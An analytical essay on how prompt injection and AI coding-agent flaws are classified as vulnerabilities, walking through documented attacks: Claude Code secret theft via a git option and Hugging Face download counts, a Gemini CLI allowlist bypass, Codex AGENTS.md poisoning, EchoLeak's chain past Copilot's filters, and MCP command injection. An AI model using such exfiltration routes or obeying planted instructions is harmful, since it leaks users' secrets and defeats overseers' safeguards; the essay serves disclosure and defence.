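These agents work inside automated workflows on GitHub, the code-hosting service. A workflow starts when someone opens an issue (a public bug report), and the agent reads it on a temporary machine. The machine often holds secrets, such as a token that allows changes to the repository. Nobody is there to approve the agent's actions, so the harness needs rules set in advance for which ones are safe.

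*Elad Meged (Novee Security)*, a set of notes on Meged's talk, describes how he broke Anthropic's workflow three times in about three months. He used the mode in which a user mentions Claude in an issue and Anthropic's defaults determine what Claude may do. Those defaults allowed some commands for git, the standard program for tracking changes to code, after 23 checks for suspicious patterns that could insert a second command. But one permitted git command has an ordinary, documented option that makes git start another program, and the checks did not flag it. The attacker's program could then collect the workflow's secrets.

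Anthropic removed most shell commands from the workflow. Meged then found that Claude Code kept two lists of read-only commands. It ran commands on the first list without asking for permission, and confined commands on the second to the project folder. The second list was shorter, so a command that appeared only on the first could read any file on the machine, including one containing the secrets. Another feature copied the agent's results to a page where the attacker could see them. Anthropic stopped that feature from exposing the results.

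The third attack used Claude Code's tool for fetching web pages. The harness normally asked for permission before contacting an unfamiliar site, but it exempted about 98 approved sites so that the agent could read documentation. One of them was Hugging Face, where anyone can publish a model and see its download count. The agent could encode a secret in the public download counts of the attacker's models by fetching particular files from them.

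GitHub assigned this last flaw a CVE ID. OSV's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026), a copy of the record in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, gives 23 June 2026 as its publication date and 2.1.163 as the fixed version. Wiz's *CVE-2026-54316* lists all versions from 0.2.54 to 2.1.162 as affected and reports two severity scores, 9.1 under CVSS version 3.1 and 6.0 under version 4.0. The record closely fits Thacker's argument because it treats the ability to put hostile text in front of Claude as a condition of the attack and places the flaw in the approval of an entire site where strangers can publish. Mynavi News counts all three Claude Code findings and names a CVE ID only for this one.

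Gemini CLI failed differently. Google's workflow approved every tool call automatically, because no one was there to ask, and relied on two other protections. Help Net Security reports that Meged tested them in the configuration that Google's documentation recommends for untrusted input. The harness ran the agent in a separate process without the secrets, but that process could still read them from its parent. An allowlist should have blocked the command needed to read them, but in automatic mode the harness ignored which shell commands were listed. If the list allowed one harmless shell command, the agent could run any shell command.

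OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026) reproduces Google's advisory of 24 April, which credits Meged and Dan Lisichkin of Pillar Security. It covers the ignored allowlist and a second flaw. When Gemini CLI ran without a user present, it automatically trusted the folder it was in and loaded settings from it, which could run an attacker's code. Novee (2026) announced a talk about a Gemini CLI attack that appears to use this second flaw. The attack works through start-up files and requires no contact with the model, so it is hard to blame the model for it.

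Google fixed both flaws in version 0.39.1 and warned that the change would break some customers' workflows. OSV's copy of the advisory, last modified on 5 May, lists no CVE ID, but Corgea's *Gemini CLI* pairs it with CVE-2026-12537. One ID for both flaws is surprising, because Google describes a separate repair for each. Locating flaws in the harness makes them countable in principle, but people can still count them incorrectly.

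The Codex finding concerned a workflow that OpenAI used to spot duplicate bug reports. One agent read a stranger's issue and classified it, an ordinary program checked the classification, and a second agent, which held a GitHub token, applied the label. Both agents worked in the same copy of the project, where Codex looks for standing instructions in a file called AGENTS.md each time it starts. The first agent could write to that file. The check on the classification passed, and the second agent then loaded the attacker's instructions as though the project's developers had written them.

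According to the notes on Meged's talk, OpenAI gave the two stages separate copies of the project, made the sandbox read-only and added AGENTS.md to the files that Codex protects. A sandbox limits which files and connections a program can use.

The Codex finding does not appear to have a CVE ID or a public advisory. One suggested reason is that the sandbox worked as designed, since it protected the files on its list and the list didn't include AGENTS.md. OpenAI is not known to have confirmed this, and Mynavi News instead attributes the flaw to a mistake in how Codex marked files as read-only. If OpenAI did extend the list to include AGENTS.md, it presumably thought the file belonged there. Another possible reason is that much of the failure lay in a workflow OpenAI had written for its own repository, not in a product that customers install and update.

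Novee sells automated security testing, so it benefits from alarming results. Google's advisory and the CVE record independently confirm the Gemini CLI allowlist flaw and the Hugging Face flaw, but the details of the other three findings rest mostly on Novee's account. Even so, in all five findings, one part of the harness labelled a command, website, folder or classification as safe, and another part relied on that label in circumstances where it no longer held. Better training might have made the model ignore these particular issues, but it would not have corrected the labels.

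### Whether the attack crossed a boundary

Suppliers often apply a related test, which is whether the attacker crossed a security boundary. To apply it, they have to establish who the attacker is, what he could already do and which separation the product promised to enforce. Microsoft (2025) describes indirect prompt injection as a technique that can lead to various security impacts, and lists theft of a user's data among the most widely demonstrated. Suppliers who take this approach treat a successful injection as a reason to investigate, and decide how to classify it based on the impact.

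Microsoft's handling of its Copilot assistant in January 2026 gives some idea of how the test works. Researchers at the security company Varonis found that an attacker could put instructions in a link to Copilot. The Hacker News' *Researchers Reveal Reprompt Attack Allowing Single-Click Data Exfiltration From Microsoft Copilot* (2026) explains that one click made Copilot start sending the victim's data to the attacker, because the safeguards against leaks applied only to the initial request. The attack gave the attacker someone else's data, and Microsoft fixed the problem.

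At about the same time, the engineer John Russell said that Microsoft had rejected four other Copilot reports. The evidence for this dispute is thin. TecnetOne's *Copilot and prompt injection security flaws or AI limitations*, a security company's blog post, says Microsoft judged that the reports did not meet its criteria for vulnerabilities. HackingPassion's *Microsoft Copilot Reprompt data theft one click*, a personal blog post, says the findings included disclosure of Copilot's hidden instructions, a way around its limits on file uploads, and commands that ran inside its sandbox.

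The boundary test could plausibly explain the different outcomes, though neither account gives Microsoft's full reasoning. A user who reads Copilot's hidden instructions, or runs a command in a sandbox built for running commands, may not have reached anything that belongs to another person. The upload limit is more debatable, because users could reasonably expect it to hold if Microsoft had presented it as a protection.

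The test discourages reports about chatbots that merely say something silly, and it agrees with the CVE rule that a vulnerability needs a security impact. Its weakness is that the supplier decides where the boundaries are. Anthropic's documentation warns that attackers can bypass the filter that cleans incoming text, so the filter is evidently not the boundary, and Meged asked what the boundary was.

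Anthropic's response to Meged's second finding shows why the answer matters, because a gap that crosses no security boundary by itself can become part of a later attack. According to the notes on his talk, Anthropic first replied that reading files outside the project was beyond its current threat model and that it had never intended the restriction as a security barrier. It added that it would be interested in a way to steal data. The reply was defensible, since an attacker gains little from making an agent read a file if he never receives the contents. But Anthropic then blocked only the method Meged had used to send data out and still let the agent read the files, so his third attack needed only a new way to send the data out.

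### When every part works as specified

Meged told Help Net Security that a command gets approved because it looks safe, and its output gets published because publishing is the default. "Neither decision is wrong alone," he said. If the harness is allowed to read the file and publishing results is a documented feature, the secrets end up on a public page even though no component has broken its specification.

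The view can still apply when one supplier ships both the model and the harness. Customers can reasonably assume a policy that strangers must not obtain the product's secrets. The combination violates that policy even if each part does what its developers intended, so the specification was wrong. Meged proposes that the harness check a command, file or result again when using it, instead of relying on an earlier label. The supplier can make that change in a numbered version, which a CVE record can reference.

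Even if the flaw lies in the software around the model, developers may still have to fix it one bug at a time. SoylentNews' *SearchLeak exploit shows why the industry's approach to LLM security fails* describes another Copilot flaw, which Microsoft patched and gave its highest severity rating. Copilot had a safeguard that turned its output into harmless plain text, but it ran only after the browser had begun to display the answer and had sent an image request carrying the victim's data. The article argues that suppliers keep adding makeshift safeguards but cannot stop the models from being tricked. Someone who places the flaw in the surrounding software can answer that a safeguard that runs too late is an ordinary bug with an ordinary fix. Both are right about SearchLeak, and the same answer will be available for each later bug.

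Responsibility is harder to assign when the components come from different suppliers. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents' sandboxes without ever breaking them* describes Pillar Security's attacks on Cursor, Codex, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity. The agent stayed inside its sandbox and wrote a file in the project, as its rules permitted. A trusted program outside the sandbox later ran the file. Both suppliers can say their software did its job, since the agent is meant to write project files and the other program is meant to run them. Google downgraded the two findings that concerned its tools.

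CVE-2026-54316 suggests assigning a flaw to the product that wrongly treated something as safe. Hugging Face's download counter and the web request both worked as documented, but Claude Code treated every address on Hugging Face as safe, so the record names Claude Code. The same reasoning would assign each of Pillar's findings to whichever product treated a project file as safe to run, or safe for an agent to write, without checking, and sometimes to both products.

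Some leaks involve no such assumption. A company might have an agent answer customers' emails using its internal notes, and a stranger might write in and persuade the agent to include a confidential note in its reply. The agent is allowed to read the notes, and its job is to reply to strangers. The reply goes to the person who wrote in, and the harness has no reliable way to tell a confidential sentence from a helpful one. The company could take away the notes or have an employee approve every reply, but either change would remove much of the reason for having the agent.

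Someone who locates all flaws in the harness can give two answers about this leak. One is that the harness did nothing wrong, so there is no vulnerability and the leak goes unrecorded. The other is that the whole design is the vulnerability, in which case the record has no fixed version to recommend. The only thing that clearly went wrong is that the model took a stranger's sentence as an instruction, and this view does not count that as a flaw.

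## The view that prompt injection is itself a vulnerability

Daniel Miessler considers prompt injection a vulnerability. He had debated the question with his friend Thacker, and he replied to Thacker's post in *Is Prompt Injection a Vulnerability?* (2025). He thinks a model's inability to tell instructions from data is a vulnerability in any application built on the model, even if the application's operators have good reasons to accept it.

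Miessler considers prompt injection a vulnerability because whoever is responsible for an application has to consider everything that adds to its total risk, including the ways an attack can get in. He still finds the opposing argument fairly compelling. It compares prompt injection to a hose that carries poisoned water into a garden. The hose is only the means of delivery, and the vulnerability is that the plants are susceptible to poison.

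Miessler compares prompt injection to the risk the Pope takes by getting close to thousands of strangers. He calls that closeness a vulnerability, even though the job requires it. A vulnerability is still a vulnerability after people accept the risk. Companies similarly accept the risk of prompt injection because an agent that read no outside text would be useless for most of the work they want done.

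Someone might object that closeness to crowds is just part of being Pope, and that the vulnerability would be poor screening or missing bulletproof glass. Miessler answers that calling something a vulnerability affects what people do next. If the Pope's staff call the closeness a vulnerability, they may think of using a body double or a hologram. If engineers call the confusion of instructions and data a vulnerability, they may look for a way to sign instructions, or for hardware that separates the two.

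That is a good reason for designers to use the word, but a weaker one for a public catalogue. A company's private list of risks can include anything that might go wrong, whereas a CVE record has to give outsiders information about a particular product. Miessler partly concedes this in a note. He accepts that bug bounty programmes should ask for a specific attack and a demonstrated impact, because they exist to deal with acute problems and because reports that show only prompt injection are overwhelming the people who sort them. A CNA's job is closer to running a bounty programme than to designing a product.

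Miessler's view handles the cases that are difficult for Thacker's. When a stranger talks a customer-service agent into quoting a confidential note, Miessler can explain what went wrong without inventing a fault in the harness. The company may still decide to keep the agent and accept some leaks.

Supporters of this view often cite OWASP's rankings. OWASP puts prompt injection first in its list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models, and Help Net Security reports that OWASP also connects it to six of the ten categories in a separate list for agents. The first list shows how seriously practitioners take the problem, but it is a ranking of risks, not a standard for which flaws deserve an identifier. The second could even support Thacker's position, since something linked to six different categories of failure looks rather like a common way of causing them.

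### The SQL precedent

Miessler has a stronger argument from SQL injection, which has its own entry, CWE-89, in the list of flaw types. Security people long ago concluded that the flaw was the program's confusion of commands with data, not the web form that delivered the text. Prompt injection involves the same confusion, so Miessler thinks consistency requires the same classification.

NVIDIA used SQL injection to argue instead that the record should name the application. The two arguments are partly compatible. In an ordinary SQL injection, the application gets the blame because its programmer didn't use a safe method that the database offered. That method is the parameterised query, a command with blanks for the input, which keeps the visitor's text separate from the database command.

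A programmer who combines instructions with untrusted text and sends both to a language model has no equivalent method to use. Miessler admits this in another note, where he calls the situation much worse than SQL injection. He also reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told him a solution would require a fundamental advance in computer science.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre is wary of the comparison mainly because of this difference. David C extends the point to cross-site scripting, in which a web page runs a stranger's text as code, and to buffer overflows, in which oversized input can end up running as part of a program. In all these cases, data and instructions work differently inside the machine, and a good repair enforces the difference. Some ARM processors, for instance, can tag memory with its purpose and keep the two separate. Data and instructions don't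 work differently inside a language model, so a repair has no such difference to enforce.

He also fears that companies are building AI into most applications as carelessly as developers once built websites on databases. People first described SQL injection in the 1990s, but attacks peaked around 2010, by which time many websites used databases and their developers had done little about the problem. A decade of breaches led to better defaults, and the flaw is now rare on websites. If he is right, breaches from prompt injection may be harder to stop, because it has no equivalent of the fix that worked for SQL injection.

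The statement is sometimes read as endorsing Miessler's position. David C does call prompt injection a class of application vulnerability, but he defines it more narrowly than that reading suggests. His definition covers applications whose developers mix their own instructions with untrusted content and then treat the model's answer as if a robust boundary had separated the two. A developer who assumes that strangers can steer the model, and limits its tools accordingly, hasn't made that mistake.

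He likes a design rule that came from a conversation between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges should fall to that person's level. In the readme case, the agent would lose permission to change the developer's settings as soon as it read the stranger's file. It would also lose permission to do most of the set-up work she asked for, so a thorough defence can make an agent much less useful.

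SQL injection is therefore a good precedent for treating the confusion of instructions and data as a type of flaw, but not for deciding what a supplier can be expected to do about it.

### Cataloguing a flaw without a complete fix

SQL injection is a type of flaw, listed as CWE-89. It has no CVE ID of its own, because the IDs go to particular applications in which someone found it. This matches the CVE definition, which begins with "an instance of one or more weaknesses in a Product". Miessler's precedent thus supports listing prompt injection as a type of flaw, as CWE-1427 already does, and assigning a CVE ID to a product in which an attacker can use it to cause harm. It doesn't support a CVE ID for the general fact that strangers can mislead language models.

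The CVE Program's rules give little support to the usual objection to cataloguing even the particular cases, which is that nobody can patch them. The program tells CNAs to assign an ID whether or not a fix exists, including for flaws in products that are no longer supported. If a record covers only products that will receive no more fixes, the CNA must tag it "unsupported-when-assigned". A record must name an affected product, but a fixed version is only recommended. The rules also recommend publication when people other than the supplier need to act or assess the risk, as a company does when deciding which mailboxes to connect to an agent.

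The comparison with old products has a weakness. Someone can clear a warning about an unsupported router by replacing it with a supported one. If every agent had a permanent record for prompt injection, switching to another agent would not clear the warning. Scanners would flag every machine with an agent on it, every night, and people would soon learn to ignore the warning.

The objection is stronger against such permanent, general records than against incomplete fixes. A record can cover one demonstrated path from a stranger's text to a particular harm, and the supplier can close that path even if the model remains just as easy to mislead. Under the rules, if an incomplete fix leaves some insecurity behind, the CNA may treat the remainder as a new vulnerability, with either a new ID or the existing one.

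### What "fixed" means

Whether a path is closed depends on how the supplier repaired the flaw. A filter, which may be a list of phrases or a classifier trained to recognise attacks, is meant to block hostile text before the model reads it. If the repair is a filter, "fixed" means that it now blocks the reported text and probably similar text.

A fix can do less than customers imagine. Researchers writing for the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, described an attack on an agent they had built with Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for making agents. Microsoft classified the flaw as critical and issued a fix within two months. The reported attack stopped working, but the researchers' tests suggested that Microsoft had mainly taught a filter to block their particular text. They had to infer this because Microsoft hadn't explained the change in detail. If they were right, a reworded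 attack might still have succeeded.

When a supplier retrains the model, "fixed" means that the model follows hostile instructions less often in the supplier's tests. Retraining may generalise better than a filter, since the model can learn to treat instructions in a file as untrusted regardless of their wording. But the fix is still measured as a rate, and that rate may differ in a later model trained for another purpose. The supplier of a hosted service can change models without giving customers a new version to install, so an old test result is hard to rely on.

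Removing a capability fixes a flaw in the ordinary sense of "fixed". If a chat window no longer loads images from other sites, an attacker can't use those images to carry data out, whatever the model writes. An engineer can check this by giving the chat window an image address directly, without involving the model. However, some customers lose a feature they liked, and the check covers only data carried out through images.

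### Tests with attackers who adapt

Suppliers and researchers have usually tested filters and training against a fixed list of hostile texts, but a real attacker whose first text fails will write another. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) reports that when researchers used a language model to keep rewriting the hostile texts in 2025, attack success against twelve popular defences rose from nearly 0% to over 90%.

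*AutoDojo* (2026) ran a similar comparison using AgentDojo, a standard set of tasks in which tool-using agents encounter planted instructions. Five defences kept the success rate of AgentDojo's fixed attacks near zero on an agent running GPT-4o-mini, but four of them failed once the attacks could adapt. The exception was Progent, which works outside the model and checks the agent's tool calls against a policy. GPT-4o-mini is an old, small model, so the comparison between defences is more informative than any single success rate.

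Progent's developers aimed adaptive attacks at the part of the system that looked weakest, a language model that updates the policy. They report that these attacks succeeded between about 0.5% and 4.2% of the time, even with a simulated user who approved every request. LaunchSafe Research set out to repeat and extend this work in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026). It used a weaker, open-weight model and ran the same tasks under three conditions: no defence with standard attacks, Progent with standard attacks, and Progent with adaptive attacks.

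According to LaunchSafe's account, such scores partly reflect how capable the agent is. An attack counts as successful only if the agent completes the attacker's task, so success can't exceed the agent's ability to do that task. A weak model may look secure because it tried to obey the attacker and failed. The same defence may score worse with a later, more competent model.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether models could keep secrets. The researchers used a language model as the attacker, which revised its strategy over hundreds of rounds based on the replies it received. They made more than 20,000 attacks on nine configurations of defences. Every configuration that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only one that held used ordinary application code to check each answer before delivering it, and it leaked nothing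 in 15,000 attacks. The researchers also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with their default safety settings. All three revealed every secret, the first two within ten rounds.

The successful filter's task was fairly easy because the developers had planted the secrets and could program the filter to look for them. Nobody can write such a check for every confidential sentence in a company's files. The test also gave the attacker an advantage by showing them each reply. Someone who leaves instructions on a web page usually sees nothing until the attack works, although they can practise on their own copy of the agent first.

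The swarm study tested more recent models with a stronger attacker, a group of agents that searched for effective hostile texts and shared what they found. It concludes that prompt injection still works on frontier models. The study also tested Siren, which it describes as the only reproducible open-source adaptive attacker available. Siren had a very low success rate even against older models, so a supplier that tested with Siren alone could have reported an excellent result.

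These experiments affect how to apply rule 4.1.6, which covers bypasses of imperfect defences and makes an exception for fundamentally ineffective techniques. A defence that stops nearly every attack on a fixed list but few from a persistent attacker could plausibly fall under that exception. But if CNAs applied the exception freely, almost every injection filter on the market would need its own CVE ID, and customers would learn very little from the records.

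The rule is more useful when the decision depends on what an attacker can do once his text gets past the filter. Bypassing the filter needn't count as a vulnerability, but having a filter shouldn't excuse the flaws an attacker can exploit after bypassing it.

### An attack that succeeds 20 times in 100

Suppose a researcher tests the readme attack in 100 fresh sessions and the agent adds the start-up command in 20 of them. Under the CVE rules, the standard is "reasonable evidence" of a vulnerability, with no minimum success rate. In principle, a single success is enough, provided the readme caused it.

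To show that, the researcher should run another 100 sessions with only the hostile sentence removed. If the agent never adds the command, the readme is the only reasonable explanation. The report should include the harness's logs, the harness and model versions, and the permission settings. Because the effect is a line in a file, nobody has to judge whether the agent's behaviour seemed suspicious.

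With 20 successes in 100 runs, the true rate is probably between 13% and 29%. If it is 20%, a supplier that tries the attack five times will see no success about a third of the time, and it needs 14 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. A handful of failed attempts is therefore weak evidence for closing the report as "not reproducible".

The low rate also matters less to an attacker who can reach many developers. If 20 developers give the agent this repository, the chance that it adds the command for at least one is almost 99%. Ordinary software has unreliable vulnerabilities too, such as race conditions, in which an attack works only if two events happen in the right order. The SearchLeak attack on Copilot used a race condition, according to ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click*.

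Some injections work much more reliably. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, an attack in which a hidden instruction in an email made ChatGPT's Deep Research agent collect data from the user's inbox and send it out. The researchers who found it reported success in all their repeated tests. A bounty programme that required an attack to work in at least half of all runs would accept ShadowLeak and reject the readme attack, although both give a stranger something he should not have. Such a threshold saves the supplier's staff time, but it is a poor test of whether a vulnerability exists.

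It takes many more runs to show that the problem is gone. The table gives the highest true success rate that is still plausible after a series of runs with no successes, meaning that any higher rate would produce such a series less than 5% of the time.

| Runs without a success | Highest plausible success rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A hundred clean runs after an update are good evidence that this readme has become much less effective, since a rate of 20% would almost never produce that result. But the rate could still be 3%, which would mean about 30 successful attacks if a thousand developers opened the repository. These estimates assume that the runs are independent and that nobody changes the model halfway through.

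Rerunning the same text can't show what a different text would do. To test a filter or a retrained model, the supplier also needs an adaptive attacker with a stated budget, such as a number of rounds. If the attacker fails, the supplier can honestly claim only that this attacker, with this budget, failed against this version. That claim is narrower than "fixed", but other people can test it.

If the supplier instead makes the harness refuse any unapproved edit to the settings file, the test becomes much simpler. An engineer can send the forbidden edit directly to the harness, try the other ways to write to that file, and check that each attempt fails. The model may still propose the edit in 20 runs out of 100, but the file won't change. A CNA could then record the vulnerability as fixed in that version. Miessler would presumably say that the underlying vulnerability remained and that the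 supplier had reduced its risk, which would also be accurate.

### Three injections that received CVE IDs

Vendors have already assigned CVE IDs to prompt injections in their own products, even though no general fix exists. The best known is EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), which affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's email and files. Researchers at Aim Security reported it in early 2025. An attacker only had to email an employee, who didn't have to click on anything.

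*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) traces how the attack got past successive safeguards. The hostile email read like a normal business request, so Microsoft's injection classifier missed it. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot drew on the email and put confidential details into a web address in its answer. Microsoft's code for removing outside links missed an alternative way of formatting them. The link was written as an image, so it loaded automatically. The browser accepted images only from approved sites, but one of these was a Microsoft Teams service that fetched other addresses on request.

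Under rule 4.1.6, the classifier's failure to catch the email would not by itself be a vulnerability, because a classifier will always miss some attacks. The overlooked link format and the Teams service are specific mistakes, each with its own fix. Someone who shares Thacker's view could therefore describe EchoLeak without treating injection as a flaw. But Microsoft's advisory called the flaw "AI command injection in M365 Copilot", according to SecurityWeek.

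Microsoft deployed the fix on its own servers in May 2025 and published the advisory on 11 June, stating that customers needed to do nothing and that it knew of no real attacks. Reddy and Gujral say that Copilot now strips embedded images and the overlooked type of link from outside content. Microsoft also reportedly added options that stop Copilot from using outside messages in some contexts. That second change comes closest to addressing the injection itself, by giving Copilot less to read. Microsoft scored the flaw at 9.3, while NVD's analysts gave it 7.5.

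The Copilot Studio record, CVE-2026-21520, is much less informative. Microsoft's *Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) appeared on 22 January with a score of 7.5. According to its description, which doesn't mention prompts or models, an outsider could view sensitive information over a network. The label, command injection, is the only clue to how. The record gives no affected version number because the product exists only as a hosted service, and it marks an official fix as available without describing the change.

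Customers learned more in April, when Capsule Security published its findings. According to CSO Online (2026), an attacker could put hostile instructions into an ordinary form, such as one made with Microsoft's SharePoint, and have the agent send data to a server the attacker controlled. Capsule had found a similar problem in Salesforce's Agentforce. One of the flaws, described as critical, reportedly didn't qualify for a CVE ID. This was presumably the Salesforce flaw, since Microsoft's had an ID by then. If so, the two suppliers responded to similar attacks with opposite decisions about identifiers.

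GitLab's case began earlier than either of Microsoft's. GitLab hosts software projects, and its assistant, Duo Chat, answers questions about them. In March 2024, a researcher known as joaxcar showed that a comment on a public issue could make Duo Chat produce an innocent-looking link containing text from a private issue. If the victim clicked the link, the attacker received the text.

The original report, *Prompt injection in combination with markdown links in Duo Chat* (joaxcar, 2024), separates the injection from the unrestricted links. joaxcar thought the injection was probably hard to fix, because it follows from how language models work. The links were easy to fix, and he suggested not displaying them, allowing only links to approved sites, or warning users before they left GitLab. GitLab accepted the report even though he estimated that the attack worked about one time in three and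 needed some help from the victim.

GitLab assigned CVE-2024-3303 and released a fix on 12 February 2025, nearly eleven months after the report. In the CVE record, GitLab (2025) lists three fixed versions and attributes the vulnerability to inadequate handling of input to a language model, the flaw joaxcar thought hard to fix. In the release notice, GitLab (2025) calls the vulnerability "mitigated", but it uses that word for every security flaw listed, including conventional ones. Neither document describes the change, so a customer can't tell from them whether GitLab restricted the links, as joaxcar recommended, or tried to make the model harder to mislead.

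Similar flaws soon turned up in the same products. Legit Security's *Remote Prompt Injection in GitLab Duo* describes another attack, since patched, that could steal source code from private projects. SecurityBuzz's *GitLab’s AI Vulnerability Highlights the Dark Side of Prompt Injection* reports that GitLab later issued an emergency update for CVE-2025-6945, another prompt injection flaw in its AI features. At Microsoft, SearchLeak followed EchoLeak and received its own ID, CVE-2026-42824.

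Thacker could treat this series as separate bugs, and Miessler could treat it as one vulnerability that keeps being exploited in new ways. UC Today's *Microsoft Closes Critical Copilot Attack Path* notes that researchers expect further attacks on the weakness behind SearchLeak. A company would still have to decide how much of its email and files Copilot should be able to read. If it relied only on the records, it would conclude that it had nothing left to do because Microsoft had fixed each flaw.

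## The view that the user's permission settles the matter

A company decides how much of its email Copilot may read, and many suppliers apply the same reasoning to everything else an agent does. They argue that if the person in charge allowed the action, the product worked, and the attacker or the user's choice is to blame for any harm. Several suppliers gave roughly this answer to OX Security, a company that had found ways to make coding agents start an attacker's program.

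### The suppliers' case

Tests are code, so a developer who lets an agent run a project's tests has let it run code, which the agent may have just written. No supplier can build an agent that runs only harmless tests, but the supplier can explain what running them involves, ask the user first and respect the answer. An agent that overruled its user whenever it saw a sign of danger would refuse a lot of ordinary work and still miss the cleverer attacks.

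Suppliers make a similar argument about the trust dialog. When a developer declares a folder trustworthy, the supplier has no better information than she does, since it doesn't know who wrote the files or how she got them. The folder can also harm her without an agent, because build scripts and package installers have run project code with the developer's own rights for decades. A supplier that promised to protect her from a folder she had vouched for would be promising more than the makers of her compiler and package manager ever have.

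A supplier can repair a defect, such as a missing check, in the next version. If an action that the user knowingly approved through a documented choice also counted as a vulnerability, the supplier could fix it only by removing the choice, and people who wanted the choice would move to a product with fewer checks.

Another argument for this view concerns incentives. Approval prompts annoy users, so suppliers are always under pressure to remove them. If a supplier shows a clear prompt but gets no credit for it when something goes wrong, it has one less reason to keep showing it.

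All this is persuasive when the user knew what she was allowing and the risk was hers to take, but many of the disputed cases don't meet both conditions.

### Precedents from Windows and code editors

Microsoft draws this kind of line for Windows in its servicing criteria, first published in 2018, which explain which reports lead to a security update. Microsoft asks whether the flaw defeats a security boundary or security feature it has committed to defend, and whether the flaw is severe enough. The separation between two users' accounts is a boundary, as is the separation between an ordinary program and the kernel, the core of the operating system. The separation between an administrator and the kernel is not, because administrators are already allowed to install drivers and change the kernel.

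Agent suppliers can fairly cite that example. A user who has turned on automatic approval for every command is in much the same position as the administrator. A report that her agent can now run any command contains nothing that isn't already in the manual.

The criteria also cover protections that make attacks harder but are not guaranteed to stop them. One is User Account Control, which prompts the user for approval before a program gets administrator rights. Microsoft does not normally treat a way around this prompt as a vulnerability that requires an update.

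A supplier that answers a report with "the user approved it" is relying on the approval prompt to separate what the user wanted from what an attacker wanted. That makes the prompt a security boundary, whatever the supplier calls it, and any way around it a vulnerability. Suppliers can treat approval prompts as a courtesy, as Microsoft treats User Account Control, or treat the user's answer as decisive, but they can't reasonably do both. The record for CVE-2026-54316, a flaw in Claude Code's web fetching, fits the second approach, since the flaw let requests go out without the usual prompt.

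Code editors offer a closer precedent. In 2021, Microsoft's Visual Studio Code introduced Workspace Trust, which can open an unfamiliar folder in a restricted mode. The developer can read the files, but the editor won't run the project's tasks or start its debugger until she says that she trusts the authors. This gives the people who sort reports a usable rule. The editor has a flaw if a folder's code runs before she answers, but not if it runs afterwards, because she agreed to that. The restricted mode also lets her look at the files first, so her answer is better informed.

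The precedent applies only partly to coding agents. An editor mostly runs what the developer starts, while an agent chooses what to run. More importantly, Workspace Trust has the user decide whether to trust the people who wrote the folder. An agent also reads web pages and bug reports that those people never saw, and the user's trust in them is no reason to trust that content.

### A setting that starts a program

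OX Security's findings concern local MCP servers, which the harness starts by running a command from its settings. The harness then exchanges messages with the server through standard input and output, the plain text channels that operating systems give programs. Developers call this setup stdio. It is simple and needs no network connection, but anyone who can write to those settings can choose which program the harness runs.

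Anthropic, which created MCP, publishes development kits so that other companies don't have to write this code. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* explains that the kits run whatever command they receive. If the command starts an MCP server, the kit returns a connection to it. Otherwise, it returns an error, but only after the command has run.

The researchers came across this in GPT Researcher, an open-source research agent that let people configure their own MCP server. According to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain*, they first suspected a component from LangChain, which makes tools for building agents, then traced the behaviour to Anthropic's original code.

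The summary page of OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* (April 2026) calls the problem a critical flaw in the design of MCP and reports more than 150 million downloads and up to 200,000 vulnerable servers. The download figure measures how widely people use the software, so it includes applications that aren't open to this attack because they never give outsiders access to their server settings. OX's stronger evidence is that it ran commands on six companies' live services.

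OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* lists twelve CVE IDs from the project. The table groups the named products by how the attacker's command got into the settings.

| How the command got in | Products with a CVE ID for the finding | Products without one |
|---|---|---|
| Through a settings screen | GPT Researcher, LiteLLM, Agent Zero, LangBot, Fay, Bisheng, Jaaz, Langchain-Chatchat | LangFlow |
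| Inside the arguments of a permitted command | Upsonic, Flowise | |
| In a direct request, although the settings screen offered no local servers | DocsGPT | LettaAI |
| Through an edit by a misled coding agent | Windsurf | Claude Code, Cursor, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot |

The advisory also covers three products that OX does not name, and it lists five earlier CVE IDs that other researchers obtained for related flaws, one of them in Cursor.

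In most of these cases, a person reached a settings screen and entered a command without misleading a model, so the flaw is a fairly conventional one for a web application. LangFlow, a tool for building agents that IBM owns, gave a session token to anyone who requested one, and OX found more than 900 copies of it reachable from the internet. No supplier could claim that the owners of those machines had agreed to let strangers run programs on them. OX reported the problem on 11 January 2026 and got a direct acknowledgement on 18 March, but the advisory still lists no CVE ID.

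Permission matters more where the attacker had to log in. An operator of LiteLLM, which gives applications a single way to reach many models, may allow certain users to add MCP servers. Whether that includes permission to run any program on the operator's machine depends on what the operator could have known. LiteLLM's developers changed this behaviour, so they evidently thought it gave users too much power. Bisheng, a platform for building AI applications, let anyone register, so having an account there hardly showed that the operator trusted the user.

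Upsonic, a framework for building agents, allowed only certain commands, but OX got around the list by putting its own command in the arguments of a permitted one. Upsonic responded with a warning about running arbitrary commands. If the suppliers are right that an informed choice settles the matter, a clear enough warning fully fixes the flaw. OX evidently disagrees, because its advisory still lists every version as affected.

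### What Anthropic and the others replied

Anthropic gave OX Security two answers, which press coverage has tended to conflate. One concerned the protocol. According to OX, Anthropic called the behaviour "expected", described stdio as a secure default and said that developers were responsible for cleaning up input. Anthropic declined to change the design and did not object when OX said that it would publish.

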